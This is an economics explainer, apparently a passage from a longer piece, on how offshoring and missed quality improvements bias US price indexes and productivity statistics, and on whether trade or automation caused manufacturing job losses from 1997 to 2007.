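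In their 2026 paper, Atalay and colleagues discuss the 2011 article, but they do not cite Reinsdorf and Yuskavage or test missed supplier switching as a cause of the gap. They did test other explanations. Retailers' margins had risen slightly, so shrinking margins could not explain the fall in consumer prices. Excluding industries that mainly make specialized products barely changed the result for manufacturing. But they did not subtract the effect of the CPI's averaging formula, which Reinsdorf and Yuskavage estimated at 0.4 point for durable goods.

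One of their tests bears indirectly on supplier switching. The main estimate assumes that the error in import prices is 1.5 times the error in domestic producer prices. Raising that ratio to 2.5 cuts the estimated understatement of manufacturing productivity from 0.65 to 0.44 point. If the entire error were in import prices, official productivity growth would be too high.

Still, other figures in the 2026 paper suggest that quality is the main explanation. Imports rose from 12 percent of consumer spending on manufactured goods in 1997 to 18 percent in 2007, then slipped to 16 percent by 2023. If switching from domestic to foreign suppliers had caused most of the gap, the estimated error should have shrunk sharply once imports stopped gaining share. For durable goods, it shrank only from 1.45 points a year before 2009 to 1.31 points afterwards.

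Switching among foreign suppliers could have caused some of the gap to persist. But a 2014 study by Kim and Reinsdorf, cited by Reinsdorf and Yuskavage, found in import price records for televisions and cameras that unmeasured technological progress mattered more than switching between countries. The strongest evidence for supplier switching comes from apparel, because so much production moved abroad and clothing technology changes slowly, although the averaging formula might account for that gap. Unmeasured quality improvement is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap in electronics, and supplier switching is more plausible for goods whose production moved abroad before 2007.

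Fabrício Pitombo Leite raises a different objection in *Are the prices right?*, a paper for an input-output economics conference. Leite calculated productivity for the world economy from tables of what industries buy from each other. He argues that if Atalay and colleagues were right, using the same deflator for final goods and inputs should give higher productivity growth than using separate ones. For 2000–2014, the two methods gave almost the same decline. For 1965–2000, the single deflator gave much lower growth, about 12 percent in total, compared with 95 percent for separate deflators. This is weak evidence against the US estimate, because the study covers the whole world and does not compare consumer and producer prices for any individual product.

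### Proposed and adopted remedies

William Alterman's proposed survey of input buyers would let the invented factory report that the price it pays fell from $6 to $3. Nakamura and colleagues warn that an index built from that survey could still leave out the saving, because BLS does not normally average the prices of items from different producers, even when the items meet the same specification.

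They recommend "hybrid" indexes, which use the average price paid for a narrowly defined product across all its sellers. If the factory bought 100 parts at $6 last month and now buys 50 at $6 and 50 at $3, the average falls to $4.50 and the hybrid index falls 25 percent, while a conventional index shows no change. When everyone pays the same price, the two methods give the same result.

BLS largely abandoned average prices after a committee under the economist George Stigler criticized them in 1961. Averages for broad categories mix price changes with changes in what people buy. The average price of a rug can fall because buyers switch from pure wool to wool-rayon blends. Nakamura and colleagues reply that this problem does not arise when products are defined as narrowly as a single bar code. But companies use different bar codes even for identical goods, so someone would still have to decide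 whether a Chinese part and an American part are the same product.

BLS is returning to average prices for homogeneous imports, but these averages still exclude US suppliers. It also extended hedonic adjustment in the producer price index to microprocessors in 2016 and broadband in 2018. According to Atalay and colleagues, BLS does not revise earlier years when it introduces such an adjustment, so the errors in older figures remain.

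### The bias after 2007

Like Reinsdorf and Yuskavage, Houseman and her coauthors ended their estimates in 2007, after a period in which low-cost foreign suppliers gained market share rapidly. Atalay and colleagues cover the years to 2023 but do not estimate the savings from switching to cheaper suppliers. Diewert and Nakamura's formula implies that the bias disappears when the low-cost suppliers' share stops growing, even if the share remains high. The bias changes sign if buyers return to more expensive suppliers.

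Tariffs could have this effect. If a tariff more than doubled the cost of the $3 part in the example, the factory might return to its US supplier at $6. It would then pay $600 instead of $300 for the same 100 parts, but neither price index would record an increase. In the statistics, the factory would appear to use twice as many parts to make the same output, so its measured productivity would fall. More realistically, if suppliers charging 30 percent less than their competitors lost 5 percentage points of market share, the indexes would not capture a 1.5 percent rise in input prices.

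This can happen even if production does not return to the United States. Houseman and colleagues found a much larger discount for China than for Mexico. A manufacturer that moved its orders from China to Mexico to avoid a tariff would therefore probably pay a higher price before tariffs, and the import index might not capture the increase.

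## Does high productivity growth show that automation took the jobs?

High productivity growth does not by itself show that automation took the jobs. Measured productivity also rises when factories import parts they used to buy from US suppliers, when labor-intensive plants close, and when products improve. Offshoring bias also inflates measured productivity growth, but even by the largest estimate, it accounts for only a small part of the gap between rising output and falling employment.

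### The case for automation

From 1997 to 2007, manufacturing's real value added grew 3 percent a year, or about 35 percent in total, while the sector lost 3.5 million jobs, a fifth of its workforce. If output per worker had not changed, that growth would have required 35 percent more workers. Houseman and colleagues noted that official output per hour grew 4.1 percent a year in manufacturing and 2.7 percent in all nonfarm business. If machines made this productivity growth possible, automation seems to account for the entire job loss.

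Higher productivity does not always reduce employment. It lowers prices, and customers may buy so much more that factories keep all their workers. The automation explanation therefore also depends on demand responding weakly to lower prices. Its supporters often point to farming, where machines displaced most workers because people eat only so much. In a 2010 footnote, Houseman and her colleagues accepted part of this account, attributing manufacturing's shrinking share of GDP in current dollars to faster productivity growth combined with weak demand for additional goods.

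In 2009, Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, explained manufacturing's job losses in a line that Houseman and colleagues quoted: "In two words, productivity growth." The White House took a similar view that December in *A Framework for Revitalizing American Manufacturing* (Executive Office of the President, 2009), which described factory workers as often "victims of their sector's own success". In *Trade vs. Productivity*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Nager (2017) wrote that many economists and pundits blamed automation for most of the 5 million factory jobs lost since 2000, though a growing minority disagreed.

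Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found the same view in policy papers, news reports and a widely cited study by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University. Hicks and Devaraj calculated how many more workers each industry would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. The total was 3.9 million in the computer industry and nearly 600,000 in the auto industry, where they attributed 93 percent of job losses to productivity growth.

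### How much the bias changes over ten years

The table shows how much offshoring bias affects growth in real value added from 1997 to 2007. The growth figures, in percent, are compounded from the annual rates that Houseman and colleagues published. The first row is their baseline for measuring the bias. It uses domestic price indexes for all materials, so its figures are slightly below the totals of 35 and 10 percent from the official price indexes.

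| Calculation | All manufacturing | Without the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for offshoring | 32 | 9 |
| Smallest correction | 30 | 8 |
| Largest correction | 26 | 4.5 |

The largest correction removes a fifth of the growth in value added for manufacturing as a whole and half of the growth outside the computer industry. But it closes little of the gap between output and jobs. Value added rose 32 percent while the number of workers fell by a fifth, so value added per worker rose 65 percent. The largest correction lowers that figure only to 57 percent. If value added per worker had stayed flat, total value added would have fallen by a fifth, and the bias would have to be about 5 percentage points a year, ten times the largest estimate.

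Even outside the computer industry, value added per worker grew substantially. If employment there also fell by a fifth, value added per worker rose 36 percent before the correction and 31 percent after it. The corrected increase is about 2.7 percent a year, the same as the official growth in output per hour for all nonfarm business. The comparison is rough because one figure is per worker and the other per hour, but it suggests that most of manufacturing had ordinary productivity growth and unusually slow output growth. Ordinary productivity growth reduces employment when output barely grows, so an explanation of the job losses also has to account for the slow output growth.

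### Imported parts and closed plants

The official series for output per hour in manufacturing does not subtract imported parts, so offshoring bias does not affect it. But offshoring itself still raises the series, both when an imported part replaces one from a US supplier and when a factory starts importing a part it used to make itself. In the second case, the factory's output stays the same and its hours fall.

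The economists Lucy Eldridge and Michael Harper estimated that imported materials accounted for 20 percent of the growth in manufacturing's labor productivity from 1997 to 2006. The official growth rate was 4.1 percent a year, so imported materials contributed about 0.8 percentage point. The remaining 3.3 percent is still above the rate for nonfarm business. Imports may have contributed more than this estimate, because price indexes that miss the savings from offshoring also understate the growth in real imports.

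Outsourcing within the United States has a similar effect. When a factory uses staffing agency workers, official statistics count them in the service sector. Houseman reported that manufacturers used about a million more of these workers in 2000 than in 1989. Counting them in manufacturing would turn a 4 percent fall in that sector's employment over those years into a 1.3 percent rise. She judged that the shift to agency workers played only a small part in manufacturing job losses after 2000.

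Import competition also changes which factories survive. When labor-intensive plants close, average output per worker rises even if the remaining plants install no new machines. Thomas Holmes of the Minneapolis Fed studied makers of wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, whose production requires skilled handwork and is hard to automate. As Asian imports surged between 1997 and 2007, most of the large US plants closed and employment in the industry fell by half. Holmes examined two very large plants that survived. One made ready-to-assemble furniture, which left the most labor-intensive step to the customer, and had mechanized the application of the finish. The other imported all of its wooden furniture from China.

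### Better products

The computer industry accounted for most of manufacturing's measured growth, and much of that growth came from improvements in its products. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new computer because it is faster, statisticians count 100 new computers as 115 old ones. Measured output per worker rises 15 percent, although the same workers make the same number of machines. From 1977 to 2016, the industry's measured real output rose 19,257 percent, compared with 45 percent for the rest of manufacturing. Houseman argued that this growth had little to do with automation, because computer and semiconductor production had long been automated.

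The Ball State figure for computers is misleading. Its 3.9 million "unfilled" jobs are more than five times the number the industry lost. The calculation treats one 2010 computer as equivalent to several from 2000 and counts the workers each of those would have needed, but a faster computer does not take fewer people to build.

Quality adjustments affect the auto industry too. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's real value added grew about 3.5 percent a year. Houseman attributed the difference partly to quality adjustment and said it was also consistent with offshoring and restructuring. She accepted that automation may have eliminated jobs in the industry, but productivity figures cannot show how many.

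### What Houseman concluded in 2018

Houseman used the arithmetic behind the automation argument to test it. Employment growth equals output growth minus growth in output per worker, so a comparison of manufacturing with the private sector as a whole gives

shortfall in job growth = shortfall in output growth + lead in productivity growth

From 1977 to 2016, employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly in manufacturing than in the private sector. Slower output growth accounted for 15 percent of that shortfall, and faster productivity growth for 85 percent. When Houseman removed the computer industry from both manufacturing and the private sector, the shares became 61 percent for output and 39 percent for productivity.

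Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth had found an even larger change for various periods between 1987 and 2011. When computers were excluded, productivity grew at almost the same rate in manufacturing as in the private sector, so productivity growth could explain none of the shortfall. Houseman thought later revisions to the official data probably explained some of the difference between their result and hers.

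The remaining 39 percent also includes outsourcing, product improvements in other industries and the closing of labor-intensive plants, so it is not an estimate of automation. The 61 percent does not measure the effect of trade either, because weak demand at home, weak exports and competition from imports would all appear in the equation as slow output growth.

Houseman's 2018 conclusions go well beyond those of the article she and her coauthors published in 2011. In a 2010 version of that article, they concluded that productivity had contributed somewhat less to manufacturing growth than the statistics showed, and that trade had contributed more. They also warned that studies might underestimate the effects of imports, because some import growth would appear as "false productivity gains". But they did not estimate how many jobs either trade or automation had eliminated.

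In 2018, Houseman called trade and globalization the major factor in the job losses of the 2000s. Offshoring bias is only a small part of that argument, and she uses it mainly to explain why researchers understate the growth of real imports. Her case against the automation explanation rests much more on the computer industry and on other economists' studies of employment.

### Missed quality does not revive the argument

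Atalay and colleagues find that official figures understate manufacturing productivity growth, but they attribute the missing growth mainly to better products, so their finding does little to strengthen the case that automation took the jobs. Suppose the invented factory, which makes 100 units with 20 hours of labor, improves each unit enough to make it worth 15 percent more. With a correct price index, measured output and output per hour would both rise 15 percent, but the factory would still need 20 hours of labor. If it instead installed a machine and made the original 100 units in 10 hours, output per hour would double and the factory would need half as much labor.

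Correcting for quality improvements that the statistics miss would raise measured output and productivity by the same amount and leave the number of jobs unchanged. The correction would increase the share of the employment shortfall attributed to productivity in Houseman's equation, but it would not show that machines had replaced more workers. It would, however, weaken her claim that output barely grew in most of manufacturing, because some of the missing growth is outside the computer industry.

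### Separating trade from automation

Automation may still have eliminated many jobs. A factory can replace workers with machines while the statistics overstate its productivity, and it can automate one task while offshoring another. To estimate how much each contributed to job losses, economists have compared industries, firms and regions that differed in their exposure to imports or new technology.

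Several of the trade studies that Houseman reviewed found large effects on manufacturing employment. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets and linked a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar attributed 13 percent of the decline from 1993 to 2011 to multinational companies' offshoring of inputs. Douglas Campbell estimated that a strong dollar, which makes imports cheaper and US exports more expensive, explained 1.5 million of the jobs lost between 1995 and 2008. These estimates cannot be added together, because they cover different years and overlapping causes. A strong dollar, for example, eliminates jobs partly by increasing imports from China.

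Daron Acemoglu and colleagues examined industries that invested heavily in information technology between 1980 and 2009. Once they excluded the computer industry, the link between this investment and productivity growth largely disappeared. Where technology-intensive industries did have rapid productivity growth, their output fell and their employment fell even faster. Automation should have lowered these industries' costs and increased their sales, so the pattern fits import competition better than automation.

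Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that places with many routine manual jobs, which are easier to automate, had no net fall in employment. Within manufacturing, the effects of automation were strongest in the 1980s and much weaker by the 2000s. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that robots could greatly reduce employment in the future, but Houseman noted that too few robots were in use to explain much of the decline that had already happened.

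Investment figures also count against a surge of automation in the 2000s. ITIF (2012) reported that the manufacturing capital stock, which includes buildings and machines, grew 2 percent that decade, compared with 20 to 50 percent in earlier decades. The 2 percent figure may be too low, because price indexes can miss the savings from cheaper imported machinery. But manufacturers that were rapidly replacing workers with machines would normally have added much more capital.

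In *Trends in Manufacturing in the United States*, Dicandia (2026) reports that manufacturing's share of employment has declined more recently even though its productivity growth has slowed. She attributes the declining share to fewer workers entering the sector. Manufacturing's share of jobs can therefore shrink without rapid productivity growth.

Houseman's review presents good evidence that trade was a substantial cause of the job losses in the 2000s, but the evidence is less conclusive on whether it was the main cause. The best-known estimate links Chinese imports to only a quarter of the decline, although it leaves out other effects of trade. The automation studies cover information technology, routine work and robots, but not every way a factory can save labor.

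Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found support for both trade and technology as causes in data on individual firms and plants, but emphasized how hard it is to estimate the total effect of either. One difficulty is that import competition can lead companies to automate, so that trade and automation both contribute to the same job losses. In 2000, Congress voted to make normal trade relations with China permanent, which removed the threat of a sudden tariff increase. Earlier work by Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that the industries most affected by the change lost more jobs, partly because US manufacturers responded by adopting labor-saving technology.
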